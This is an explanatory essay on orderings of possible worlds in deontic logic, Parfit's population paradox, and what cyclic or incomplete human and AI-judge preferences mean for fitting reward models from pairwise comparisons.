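System E is also the logic of all betterness relations under optimality, but here transitivity changes the logic by making rational monotony valid. Suppose r is obligatory given p, and q is permitted given p. Then some optimal p-world, v, is also a q-world. Take any world u that is optimal among those where both p and q hold. It is at least as good as v, which is at least as good as every p-world. By transitivity, u is also an optimal p-world, so r is true in it. With maximality, the argument fails because u and v might be incomparable. In the painting example, the relation is transitive and the donor is permitted to use the red van, but using it cancels the duty to deliver on time.

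Interval orders also give disjunctive rationality under optimality. They are complete, so the optimal worlds are the maximal ones. Nobody has yet worked out what quasi-transitivity, Suzumura consistency and acyclicity add. Parent notes that transitivity affects the logic only when "best" means optimal, a reading many consider less appropriate when some worlds can't be compared.

### A test on Parfit's populations

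Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, applied these logics to a puzzle in population ethics. In 1984 Derek Parfit argued that, on some plausible assumptions, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He called this the repugnant conclusion. The argument proceeds by small steps, and a single step already leads to a paradox. It involves three populations:

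- *A:* everyone has an excellent life.
- *A+:* the same people as in A, plus others whose lives are less good but still worth living.
- *B:* as many people as in A+, all equally well off, with an average slightly above that of A+ but below that of A.

Three claims about populations A, A+ and B seem plausible. A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse. B is strictly better than A+, because it has more welfare and more equality. A is strictly better than B, since otherwise repeating the step would lead to the repugnant conclusion. If "at least as good as" is transitive, these claims can't all be true. Larry Temkin and others have responded by rejecting transitivity.

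Parent and Benzmüller asked whether a weaker condition could replace transitivity. They translated the comparisons between populations into statements about obligation. "X is at least as good as Y" became "X is permitted given X or Y", and "X is strictly better than Y" also required that Y be forbidden given X or Y. They entered the claims into Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs, and used its tools Sledgehammer to search for contradictions and Nitpick to search for small models in which all the claims are true.

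They tried maximality, optimality and a rule by Lewis that doesn't require any world to be best. Under Lewis's rule, q is obligatory given p if there are no p-worlds, or if q holds in some p-world and in every p-world at least as good as that one. The table shows whether the three claims are consistent.

| Condition on the relation between worlds | Maximality | Optimality | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
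| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acyclicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quasi-transitivity | Only with infinitely many worlds | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Only with infinitely many worlds | No | No |
| Interval order | No | No | No |
| Transitivity and completeness | No | No | No |

Under maximality, an acyclic relation can make all three claims true with only one world for each population. This happens when A beats B, B beats A+, and A and A+ are equally good, as in the fifth row of the earlier table. The claims remain true if A and A+ are instead incomparable, which also makes the relation Suzumura consistent, a condition the study's table leaves out. But the translated claim about A+ requires little, because maximality permits A+ given A or A+ even if the two can't be compared. Someone who says that A+ is at least as good as A normally means more than that.

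With quasi-transitivity, maximality leads to an endless sequence of worlds, each beating the one before. Take an A+ world that is maximal among the A and A+ worlds. Since A+ is forbidden given A+ or B, some B-world beats it. That B-world can't be maximal among the A-worlds and B-worlds, because B is forbidden given A or B, so another A-world or B-world beats it. By quasi-transitivity the new world also beats the original A+ world, so it can't be an A-world and must be another B-world. The same reasoning applies to that B-world, and so on without end. Sledgehammer found the contradiction in models of up to seven worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand. In their summary, they say quasi-transitivity avoids the paradox under every rule, but their proof shows that under maximality this is limited to infinite models. Goble's construction produces one by turning the acyclic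 model with three worlds into a transitive one.

Parent and Benzmüller consider this solution questionable. If worlds can get better without end, there may be no best worlds, in which case everything is obligatory under maximality.

Under optimality, four worlds are enough for a quasi-transitive example. Suppose population A exists in worlds a and a′, B in b, and A+ in a+. Let b be strictly better than a+, let b and a′ be incomparable, and let all other pairs be equally good. This relation is quasi-transitive because it has only one strict step. Among a, a′ and b, only a is optimal, so A counts as strictly better than B. World a+ is at least as good as a and a′, so A+ is permitted given A or A+. Between b and a+, only b is optimal. But neither a nor a′ is strictly better than b. B is forbidden given A or B only because b and a′ can't be compared, which is a weak basis for calling A strictly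 better.

Interval orders fail for the same reason they satisfy disjunctive rationality. Under maximality, some B-world beats a maximal A+ world, as before. The claims also require some A-world to beat a B-world that is maximal among the A+ and B worlds. In an interval order, one of the two winners must beat both losers, which contradicts the maximality of one of the losers.

Under maximality and optimality, anyone who accepts the three claims must also give up cautious monotony, which implies that fulfilling one duty leaves the others in force. When all three populations are available, B can't be among the best because it is forbidden in a choice between A and B, and A+ can't be because it is forbidden in a choice between A+ and B. So there is a duty to avoid B and a duty to avoid A+. If fulfilling the first duty left the second in force, A+ would still be forbidden in a choice between A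 and A+. But A+ is permitted in that choice, because it is claimed to be at least as good as A.

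## What do the weaker relations imply for learning from comparisons?

No published work seems to connect deontic logicians' rankings of possible worlds with reward models' rankings of responses. The nearest studies use deontic logic for other purposes. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), a language model rewrites moral reasons as conditional obligations so that a program can check the argument. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses obligations to constrain how an agent improves its policy. The implications below therefore come from general theorems about orderings, not from experiments with reward models.

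We can apply the theorems by treating each response to a prompt as a world in which the model gives that response. The best responses are then the maximal ones, which no available response beats.

### When a reward can respect the judgements

Suppose people have compared a finite set of responses. They think one response beats the other in some pairs, find both equally good in others, and can't rank the rest. A developer might ask only that a response get a higher reward than any response it beats. Such rewards exist exactly when the "beats" relation has no cycles. A cycle rules them out because rewards can't fall at every step and end where they started. If there is no cycle, the reward r(x) can be the number of steps in the longest chain from x in which each response beats the next. No response can recur in such a chain, so r(x) is finite. If x beats y, putting x in front of y's longest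 chain makes it one step longer, so r(x) is at least r(y) + 1.

The theorem of Liu and colleagues covers the special case without ties or gaps, in which some score matches every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

The developer may also want equally good responses to get equal rewards. Economists call a score that meets both demands a Richter–Peleg representation. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) shows that such a score exists on a finite or countable set exactly when the relation is Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. Uncountable sets need a further condition, but a language model with a length limit has only finitely many possible responses.

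In 1976, Kotaro Suzumura proved the extension theorem behind this result. A relation can be completed into a full ranking that keeps every strict judgement and every tie if and only if the relation is consistent. For finite sets, the proof is short. Rewards never rise along a chain of "at least as good as" and fall at each strict step, so a circle with a strict step would make some reward lower than itself. For the other direction, say that x reaches y if x is y or if a chain of "at least as good as" leads from x to y. Let r(x) be the number of responses that x reaches.

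- If x and y are equally good, each reaches everything the other does, so their rewards are equal.
- If x beats y, then x reaches everything that y reaches. But y can't reach x, because the chain from y to x and the strict step from x to y would form a forbidden circle. So x reaches at least one response more, namely itself, and has the higher reward.

*Compatible extensions and consistent closures* (2017) gives an equivalent definition of consistency. That definition suggests checking a data set by adding every judgement that transitivity implies and seeing whether any strict judgement has become a tie.

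| Judgements | Rewards for x, y, z that keep the strict judgements | Can rewards also keep the ties? |
|---|---|---|
| x beats y; y and z are equally good; x and z are unranked | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| x beats y; y beats z; x and z are unranked | 2, 1, 0 | Yes |
| x beats y; y beats z; x and z are equally good | 2, 1, 0 | No |
| x and y are equally good, as are y and z; x beats z | 1, 0, 0 | No |
| x beats y; y beats z; z beats x | None | No |

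The fourth row describes the tea drinker, whose preferences are an interval order. A score can represent them if it comes with a threshold t:

x beats y exactly when r(x) > r(y) + t(y).

Duncan Luce studied a single threshold for all options in 1956, and Peter Fishburn let the threshold vary between options in 1970. With varying thresholds, the formula can represent every finite interval order. Let r(x) be the number of responses that x beats, and let r(y) + t(y) be the largest number beaten by any response that doesn't beat y. If x doesn't beat y, then r(x) can't exceed r(y) + t(y), because x is one of the responses included in that maximum.

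If x does beat y, r(x) must exceed the limit. This is because, for any two responses in an interval order, one beats everything the other beats. If this failed for x and z, x would beat some a that z doesn't, and z would beat some b that x doesn't. Then a would be at least as good as z, and b at least as good as x. By the interval order condition, a would be at least as good as x or b at least as good as z, which is impossible because x beats a and z beats b. So if x beats y and z doesn't, x beats everything z beats and also y.

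For the three cups, r is 1, 0 and 0, and t is 0, 1 and 0. The first cup beats the third because 1 > 0, but it doesn't beat the second because 1 is not greater than 0 + 1. A reward model could learn both r and t, but training that maximises r alone would still favour the first cup over the second.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking*, learn one common threshold from comparisons in which people may answer "I can't decide". A rater chooses x over y if

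r(x) − r(y) + noise > λ,

chooses y if the left side is below −λ, and otherwise declines. With logistic noise, the choice probabilities are those of Rao and Kupper's model of ties, with λ equal to log θ. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss is strictly convex in the scores and the threshold together. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result of Drago and colleagues, which applies to two or more objectives. But the model shares the weakness of Rao and Kupper's, in which indecision can only mean that two responses are close.

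### The rankings that a reward adds

Incompleteness alone does not prevent fitting a reward. Transitive preferences are Suzumura consistent even when incomplete, so some reward preserves every strict judgement and every tie. We call such a reward faithful.

The rankings a faithful reward adds for unranked pairs can be arbitrary. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) derives a corollary from Suzumura's theorem that if a transitive relation leaves x and y unranked, one can complete it with either x above y or y above x. In the short-story example, one faithful reward puts the kind comments above the revised blunt ones and another puts them below, and the judgements give no reason to choose between the two rewards.

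Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022), in *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, give an example with four features, a to d. A person prefers d to c, c to b, and b to a. Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 for a to d fit these preferences, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. An option with a and d beats one with b and c by 6 to 5 under the first set of values, but loses by 6 to 7 under the second. Their method makes a prediction only if all the simplest models that fit the data agree on it, so here it makes none. For a given list of features and interactions, a linear program can check whether every set of values that fits the data agrees on a pair. This check is practical when a utility is a sum of known terms, but a neural reward model has no such list of terms.

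With a faithful reward, no available response beats the one with the highest reward, since any response that did would have a higher reward. Gorno and Monteiro also show that if a transitive relation has a faithful reward, then for each set of options there is a faithful reward whose highest-scoring options are exactly the maximal options in that set.

However, a response's reward may have to change with the set of available responses. When all three comments on the story are available, the kind and revised ones are maximal, so they would need equal rewards. When only the kind and original blunt comments are available, the same is true of those two. The revised and blunt comments would then have equal rewards, although the revised ones are better. A reward model that scores each response separately must therefore misrepresent one of these choices.

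#### Choosing the least distorting ranking

Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, look for the complete ranking that least distorts an incomplete one. For every subset of the options, they count the options that are maximal under only one of the two rankings. They then add up these counts and choose the complete ranking with the lowest total.

| Ranking of the three comments | Mismatches | Index |
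|---|---|---|
| Revised and kind tied, then blunt | 1 | 18 |
| Revised, then kind and blunt tied | 2 | 16 |
| Any ranking without ties that puts revised above blunt | 3 | 14 |

The first ranking goes wrong only when the choice is between the kind and the blunt comments, where it rejects the blunt ones. Nishimura and Ok prove that a best approximation always keeps every strict judgement and every tie in the original preferences, and that no more of its strict rankings could become ties without breaking one of those judgements. They also give a quicker way to find it. The index in the table is

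sum over options x of 2^(number of options that x is at least as good as, including itself),

and the best approximations are the completions with the highest index. In the first row, this is 2³ + 2³ + 2¹ = 18.

When raters had to choose and split evenly on the pairs they couldn't rank, the Bradley–Terry fit put the revised comments first, the kind ones second and the blunt ones last. That ranking has three mismatches, the most a faithful ranking can have here. If a developer used the best approximation instead, a policy that started with equal shares of each type of comment would keep giving the revised and the kind ones equally often.

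The method is oddly sensitive to the other options, though. Suppose the revised comments beat three equally poor drafts instead of one, and people can't rank the kind comments against any of the four. Tying the kind comments with the revised ones produces 12 mismatches, while tying them with the drafts produces 8. The best approximation therefore puts the kind comments at the bottom with the drafts, although nobody judged them worse than anything. With two drafts, the totals are equal. A developer who happened to sample more poor drafts would thus lower the kind comments' reward.

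This happens because every subset counts equally, including the many that contain drafts but no revised comments. The standard alternative measure counts the pairs on which two relations differ. By that measure, all faithful rankings that turn no gap into a tie are equally close to the original, so it doesn't help choose among them. Both results concern transitive preferences with gaps and don't apply to cycles.

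### Which responses are still best

In a cycle, every response loses to another, so there may be no best response. As with worlds, everything is then obligatory, because any requirement holds trivially of all the best responses when there are none.

Lewis's rule avoids this, as Parent and Benzmüller confirmed with their proof software. It says that the model's response ought to have a property if some response has it and every response at least as good as that one has it too. But the rule doesn't help much with the three-response example, because it forbids all three responses. The responses at least as good as C are C and B, so the model ought to avoid A. Those at least as good as A are A and C, so it ought to avoid B. Those at least as good as B are B and A, so it ought to avoid C. The rule still doesn't make everything obligatory, since it never requires the model to answer A.

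Parent's result that weaker forms of transitivity make no difference to the logic depends on infinite models, so it doesn't carry over to responses, which form a finite set. On a finite set, each condition guarantees something about what happens when responses are added or removed. The table lists these guarantees, which are the principles from the previous section restated for sets of responses.

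| Relation on a finite set | Principle | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | D\* | Every non-empty set has a best response. |
| Quasi-transitive | Cautious monotony | Removing responses that aren't best leaves the best ones unchanged. |
| Interval order | Disjunctive rationality | When two sets are merged, all the best responses of at least one set remain best. |
| Complete and transitive | Rational monotony | If a best response remains after a removal, no other response becomes best. |

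Each relation also has the guarantees in the rows above it. Representing preferences exactly by a single score requires the strongest condition, but a developer may need less. Suppose raters choose the best responses in each of several batches, and then compare only the winners. If the relation is quasi-transitive, this gives the same result as comparing all the responses at once, because removing the responses that lose in their batches doesn't change which are best overall. If the relation is only acyclic, the result can depend on how the developer formed the batches.

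When preferences are transitive but incomplete, merging two batches can also make each lose one of its best responses as a winner, as happened to both vans in the painting example. If the preferences form an interval order, at most one batch can lose winners this way.

### Counting only clear majorities

A developer could treat a majority as a strict preference only when the share of people who choose x over y reaches a cut-off, and leave the other pairs unranked. The table shows the results for the three-response example, in which 90% choose A over B, 70% choose C over A, and 60% choose B over C.

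| Cut-off | Strict preferences | Best responses | Best if A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 50% | A over B, B over C, C over A | None | B |
| 65% | C over A, A over B | C | B and C |
| 75% | A over B | A and C | B and C |
| 95% | None | A, B and C | B and C |

At 65%, the cycle is gone and C alone is best, so the model ought to avoid both A and B. But the relation isn't quasi-transitive, because C beats A and A beats B, while C and B are unranked. If the developer blocks A, perhaps with a filter, B becomes one of the best responses, because only A beat it. Comparing responses in batches causes the same problem. If raters first compare A with C and then compare the winner with B, they end with B and C rather than C alone.

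A faithful reward exists at this cut-off, and it must rank the responses C, A, B. This puts C above B, although 60% of people prefer B. The Bradley–Terry fit to the original percentages ranks them A, C, B. This puts A above C, although 70% of people prefer C and that preference passed the cut-off.

Whether the relation is Suzumura consistent also depends on how the developer records B and C, the pair that fell short. The relation is consistent if they are left unranked, but not if they are recorded as equally good, because the reward for C would then have to be both higher than the reward for B and equal to it.

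At a threshold of 75%, only the preference for A over B remains. The relation is transitive if the other pairs are unranked, and an interval order if they are ties. The best complete approximation ranks A and C equally, with B below them. Training on that reward with a weak penalty and equal starting shares would produce a policy that answers A half the time and C half the time. People would prefer an opponent that always answers C over this policy in 60% of comparisons. They would prefer the same opponent over the policy trained on the ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards in 66%. Against an equal mixture of all three responses, the best single response is preferred in 57%.

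#### How high the cut-off must be

If everyone has a consistent ranking, a high enough cut-off always removes cycles. The shares in a cycle of n add up to at most (n − 1) · 100%, just as those in a cycle of three added up to at most 200% earlier, so the smallest share is at most (n − 1)/n. A cut-off above two thirds therefore rules out cycles of three. Ruling out every cycle among ten responses could take a cut-off above 90%, which few judgements might pass. If people's own preferences are cyclic, no cut-off is guaranteed to remove cycles, because everyone could agree on the same cycle.

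Quasi-transitivity is harder to guarantee. Even if each person has a consistent ranking, 75% of people can prefer x to y and 75% can prefer y to z while x and z split evenly. This happens if half the people rank them x, y, z, a quarter rank them y, z, x, and a quarter rank them z, x, y. A cut-off of 75% would then keep the preferences for x over y and y over z, but not x over z, which quasi-transitivity requires.

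The difficulty disappears if the Bradley–Terry model is right. Xu and colleagues point out that a cut-off on percentages is then a threshold on reward differences. If pairs that miss the cut-off count as ties, the result is an interval order. A cut-off of 65% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.62, and a cut-off of 75% to a difference of 1.10.

But when the model is wrong, applying the cut-off to the data and applying it to the fitted rewards can give different results. In the three-response example, the fitted rewards predict that people choose A over B 67% of the time, C over B 63% and A over C 53%. With a cut-off of 65%, only the preference for A over B remains, so A and C are both best. Applying the same cut-off to people's actual choices leaves C as the only best response.

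Xu and colleagues object that cut-offs on the data need a good estimate for every pair, and that developers have only rules of thumb for where to set them. Learning the threshold from "I can't decide" answers solves both problems, but it assumes a single underlying score, which rules out the cycle.

Sampling error makes the choice even less stable. Suppose 100 people judge each pair in the example and the cut-off is 65%. The observed share preferring C to A has about a 12% chance of falling below the cut-off, and then nothing beats A any more. The observed share preferring B to C has about an 18% chance of reaching the cut-off, which usually brings back the cycle.

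### Strengths and averages

Once a preference passes the cut-off, its size no longer matters. With a cut-off of 65%, the 90% majority for A over B and the 70% majority for C over A are treated the same. This is a serious limitation for reward learning, because training maximises average reward and so depends on the distances between rewards.

For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for C, A and B are faithful at the 65% cut-off, and so are rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0. If the policy starts with equal shares and β is 1, the first set gives C 67% of the time, A 24% and B 9%. The second gives C 49%, A 44% and B 7%. Both sets represent the same preferences, so choosing between them requires further information.

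The relation also doesn't determine preferences between gambles. Someone who ranks C above A and A above B might prefer a model that always answers A to one that answers C or B with equal probability, or the reverse. A policy that varies its answers is such a gamble, so judgements of single responses can't show which policy is better.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that alignment needs information about the strength of preferences, and it starts from preferences between whole models. Under its definition, one distribution of responses to a prompt is at least as good as another if switching from the second to the first would never make a model worse, whatever the model does on other prompts. These comparisons can reveal the strength of preferences because they involve gambles. But the derivation assumes that preferences between models are transitive and satisfy continuity and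 independence, so it has to restore most of the assumptions that the weaker relations were meant to avoid in order to supply the distances they lack.

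## Should training correct cycles and gaps, or keep them?

Restoring transitivity makes sense if cycles are mistakes that people would want corrected. But a cycle can come from combining several sensible rankings, and correcting it may discard what some people care about. Some philosophers think that certain cycles and gaps would remain no matter how long a person thought about them.

### Cycles as mistakes

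The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Take the buyer of Christmas ornaments, who prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Suppose she owns box 1 and would pay 50p to act on any of these preferences. A stallholder makes her three offers:

1. She can pay 50p to swap box 1 for box 3.
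2. She can pay 50p to swap box 3 for box 2.
3. She can pay 50p to swap box 2 for box 1.

If she accepts them all, she ends up with her original box and £1.50 less, and the stallholder can begin again. A writer with cyclic preferences over three drafts could waste an afternoon with a chatbot in the same way, accepting each "improved" draft until the original came back.

Suppose the buyer knows about all three offers in advance and knows that the stallholder will leave as soon as she refuses one. She would accept the third offer, so if she accepts the second, she will end up with box 1 and £1.50 less. If she refuses the second, she will keep box 3 and will have paid only 50p. She prefers box 3 to box 1, so she refuses, having paid once for a box she likes better than the one she had.

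Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump in 2020 that works even on someone who plans ahead. In a version with the ornaments, the buyer starts without a box and knows that she will face these choices:

1. She can take box 1 now for 50p, or wait.
2. If she waits, she can take box 2 for free, or wait again.
3. If she waits again, she can take box 1 or box 3 for free.

At the last choice she would take box 3. Knowing this, she would take box 2 at the second choice, because she prefers it to box 3. At the first choice, the real alternative to box 1 is therefore box 2, so she pays 50p for box 1, which she could have had for nothing by waiting twice.

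Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a rational person can adopt a plan and carry it out even if she would later prefer to deviate. The buyer could resolve to wait twice and then take box 1, which would save her 50p. But she would have to take box 1 with box 3 on the same table, although she likes box 3 better. Her preferences among plans are also cyclic, since she prefers ending with box 3 to ending with box 1, box 2 to box 3, and box 1 to box 2. Committing to a plan can stop her paying for what she could have had free, but she needs something besides her preferences to choose the plan.

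The money pump also doesn't show which preference is mistaken, or even that anyone made a mistake. If the three flatmates decided on dinner by majority vote, a caterer could keep charging them as a group to swap dishes until they were back at the first one, although each flatmate has a consistent ranking.

#### The pump for incomplete preferences

The argument is weaker for incomplete preferences. Suppose a writer can't rank a residency in Rome against one in Kyoto, and adding £100 to either doesn't settle the matter. She exchanges an offer from Rome with a £100 grant for Kyoto, then exchanges Kyoto for Rome without the grant, and so loses £100. But her preferences only permitted these exchanges, whereas the ornament buyer's preferences required her to accept every swap.

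The writer can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. If she had turned down Rome with the grant, she would refuse Rome without it. The drawback is that her choices then depend on her history. Another writer with the same preferences who had started with Kyoto could accept Rome without the grant. Critics find this odd, since declining an offer last week doesn't make Rome any worse today. The rule also requires a record of past offers, which a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh doesn't have.

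#### Removing cyclic comparisons from training data

The reason to correct cycles is more practical for AI judges. Evaluators often rank models by comparing each one with a fixed baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that AI judges have non-transitive preferences, so the ranking depends on the choice of baseline. In the three-response example, B wins 60% of comparisons against C and A wins only 30%, so using C as the baseline ranks B above A, although A beats B 90% of the time. The paper proposes a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other. This keeps the cyclic comparisons but spreads their influence, so the ranking no longer depends on one baseline.

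Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ELSPR*, remove cycles instead. They treat each comparison in an AI judge's training data as an arrow from one response to another, and look for strongly connected components, groups in which following the arrows can lead from any response to any other. The arrows inside these groups are exactly the ones that belong to cycles. For example, if A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three, only the comparisons among A, B and C are suspect. The method removes data that cause cycles and keeps the rest, which is transitive.

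On the AlpacaEval benchmark, judges trained on the filtered data showed a 13.8% reduction in non-transitivity. Their structural entropy, a measure that is lower when the overall order is clearer, fell by 0.088. Yu and colleagues also compared the discarded data with the data they kept:

| | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among human raters | 34.4% | 52.6% |
| Agreement between model and humans | 51.2% | 80.6% |

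They conclude that cycles come largely from low-quality data containing ambiguous pairs. The second row supports this better, since the model's predictions on the discarded pairs were only weakly related to people's choices. The first row is harder to interpret. Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 34.4% suggests a stricter measure, perhaps one that treats ties as a third answer or requires more than two raters to agree.

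Low agreement can mean that raters were careless, that the responses are about equally good, or that raters want different things. Deleting careless answers loses nothing, but deleting the others removes evidence that the choice was close or that people firmly disagree. A developer could separate these cases by first asking the same raters again a week later. Those who firmly disagree would repeat their answers, while careless or undecided raters often wouldn't. Giving raters more time or better pay could then separate the last two groups, since it should improve careless answers but make little difference to close calls.

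Deletion can also make a reward model less accurate. Suppose a developer breaks the cycle in the three-response example by deleting its narrowest majority, the 60% who choose B over C. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the other two percentages exactly, but it predicts that people choose C over B in 95% of comparisons, when the true figure is 40%. The fit to all three pairs predicted 63%, which was much closer. In a large data set, comparisons with other responses would usually limit this error.

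### Cycles as mixtures of sound rankings

If a cycle comes from combining consistent rankings, as the flatmates' does, a developer could learn each ranking separately. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this idea to the choices of language models themselves. These models learn from text by millions of authors and feedback from many raters, so they may answer from different perspectives at different times.

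In the study, seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. They chose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. They judged every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the question and in both orders. In nearly all cases, their choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain. Holding the wording and order fixed didn't remove the violations.

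This rules out any model that gives each item a fixed score and adds the same kind of independent noise to each score. It doesn't show that majority choices were cyclic in every case, since choices can violate the strong condition and still follow a consistent order.

In the alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose, the language model first draws one of up to five rankings. If it draws ranking k, it chooses item i over item j with probability

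α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk),

where θ_ik is item i's score in that ranking and α_k is the chance of a pure guess. The researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

They also fitted the mixture to existing human answers to the moral dilemmas. One ranking, with a weight of 59%, favors saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, puts doctors and executives above them, and a third has the remaining 15%. These weights are shares of comparisons and may differ from the shares of people who hold each view. But if the rankings reflect real views, a single reward would hide a moral disagreement.

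#### Are the rankings sound?

The rankings in a mixture can also be mistaken. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B puts it 41st in its dominant ranking and third, nearly level with New York, in two others. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% on average. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral dilemmas.

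A census can show which ranking of city sizes is wrong, but on moral dilemmas the same statistical pattern might reflect a coherent outlook or a persistent confusion, and the fit doesn't distinguish between them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings lack independent validation and that correlated noise could look similar. Their simulations recovered up to four rankings well but not five. Some results are close to the maximum of five, including an effective number of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas, so the details of those results deserve little trust.

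#### What pairs cannot reveal

Separate comparisons of pairs may not contain enough information to recover the rankings. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and others that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. Two small populations illustrate the problem:

| | Half the raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
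| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Population 2 | A, C, B | B, C, A |

People in both populations split evenly on every pair, so even unlimited separate comparisons can't tell the two populations apart. One rater's complete ranking would be enough, because the second-place option is always B in population 1 and always C in population 2.

Linked comparisons, in which each rater compares A with B and then B with C, would also work in this case if the developer records who made each judgement. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in population 1, but prefers C to B in population 2. Many data sets could support this analysis if developers kept anonymous rater labels and gave each rater overlapping pairs.

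Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to separate choices, so they rely on the assumption that each ranking follows a logistic curve. Fifty items have 1,225 pairwise win rates and their model has only about 250 unknowns, so the assumption narrows down the possibilities. But if it is wrong, the fitted rankings may not correspond to anything. Asking a language model to rank several items in one reply would be a direct check.

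#### One person with several priorities

A mixture can't explain the three-response example, in which some people must have cyclic preferences themselves. These people might still be applying sensible criteria in order of priority.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a method for learning such priorities. It resembles Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, except that the method learns the criteria as well as their order. With two rewards, the probability of choosing x over y is

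P(x clearly better on r₁) + P(neither clearly better on r₁) · P(x clearly better on r₂).

Here x is clearly better on reward rᵢ with probability σ(αᵢ · (rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)). The threshold εᵢ sets how large a difference must be to matter, and a larger αᵢ means less noise. Hüyük and colleagues show with three options that this can produce a cycle:

| Option | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
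| x | −0.6 | 2 |
| y | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0.6 | −2 |

With both thresholds and both α's set to 1, and ties split evenly, x beats y in 53% of choices, y beats z in 53%, and z beats x in 56%. On the first reward, the gap of 1.2 between x and z exceeds the threshold, but the gaps of 0.6 between x and y and between y and z don't, so the second reward has more influence on choices within those two pairs. As the noise shrinks, all three percentages approach 100%, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce.

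The study tested the method on simulated cancer treatment, where the first priority was to keep the white blood cell count high enough and the second was to shrink the tumour. The learned rewards correctly predicted 92.4% of new comparisons, compared with 89.1% for a single reward. The test favoured the method because the simulated experts followed the same kind of model that the method fits.

A second application used about 2.45 million preferences inferred from liver allocation in the United States in 2019. With a single reward, a large enough expected benefit from a transplant could outweigh any difference in how urgently patients needed it. Under the lexicographic rewards, nothing could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. That fits American practice, in which the sickest patients get the first offers and their doctors then consider the benefit. The study didn't count cycles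 in these data, but it shows that people can have defensible reasons for choices that a single reward represents poorly.

A developer who has learned the priorities still has to decide what to do about a cycle. Hüyük and colleagues define the optimal policy in their cancer simulation as the one with the highest average first reward, using the second reward only to break ties. In the example above, that rule selects z, even though people choose y over z slightly more than half the time.

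### Cycles and gaps that survive reflection

Some cycles may persist even when a person understands the options and has noticed the cycle. The philosopher Warren Quinn gave an example in 1990. A man wears a device that delivers electric current at a setting from 0 to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he turns it up one step, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so at every setting he prefers the next one. At setting 1,000 he is in agony and would gladly return the $10 million to be back at 0.

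Quinn thought the man's preferences could be reasonable. He advised choosing a sensible stopping point in advance and keeping to it. McClennen recommends the same kind of resolve against money pumps.

Critics reply that some step must harm the man more than its payment makes up for. If avoiding the final agony is worth more than $10 million to him, then avoiding the harm of the average step, out of a thousand, is worth more than $10,000. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy made an argument of this kind in 1997. A difference that the man can't detect in one comparison might still appear if he rated his pain many times at each setting.

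Adding up the steps in this way assumes that the pain added by each step matters by a fixed amount, whatever the man compares it with. Someone who thinks his preferences are reasonable can deny this and say that the difference in pain doesn't matter between neighbouring options but matters a great deal between the first and last.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have made a stronger claim, that "better than" is itself not transitive, whatever anyone prefers. Their examples usually trade the intensity of a pain against its length. A similar case could arise among answers to a medical question. The first answer contains one error that could kill someone. The next contains ten errors, each slightly less serious, and so on, until the last contains billions of misplaced commas. Each answer seems worse than the one before, because it has ten times as many errors of nearly the same gravity. Yet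 the last seems better than the first. Temkin argues that the relevant considerations depend on which options are compared. Here, the number of errors matters most when comparing neighbouring answers, while their gravity matters most when comparing the first and last.

John Broome replies that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. It is the comparative of "good", as "taller than" is the comparative of "tall", and he holds that all comparatives are transitive. If each person in a series seemed shorter than the one before, but the last seemed taller than the first, we would conclude that we had measured someone wrongly. On Broome's view, at least one of the judgements about the medical answers must be false. He especially distrusts intuitions about very large numbers, and few people can picture an answer with billions of errors.

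If Broome is right, a cycle of judgements about which responses are better must contain a mistake, but a developer still wouldn't know which judgement to overrule. Raters also report what they prefer, and their preferences can be cyclic even if betterness isn't. Those cycles can still help predict what raters will choose. Similarly, if chess players beat one another in a circle, we might refuse to call any of them the strongest, but the results would still help us predict the next game.

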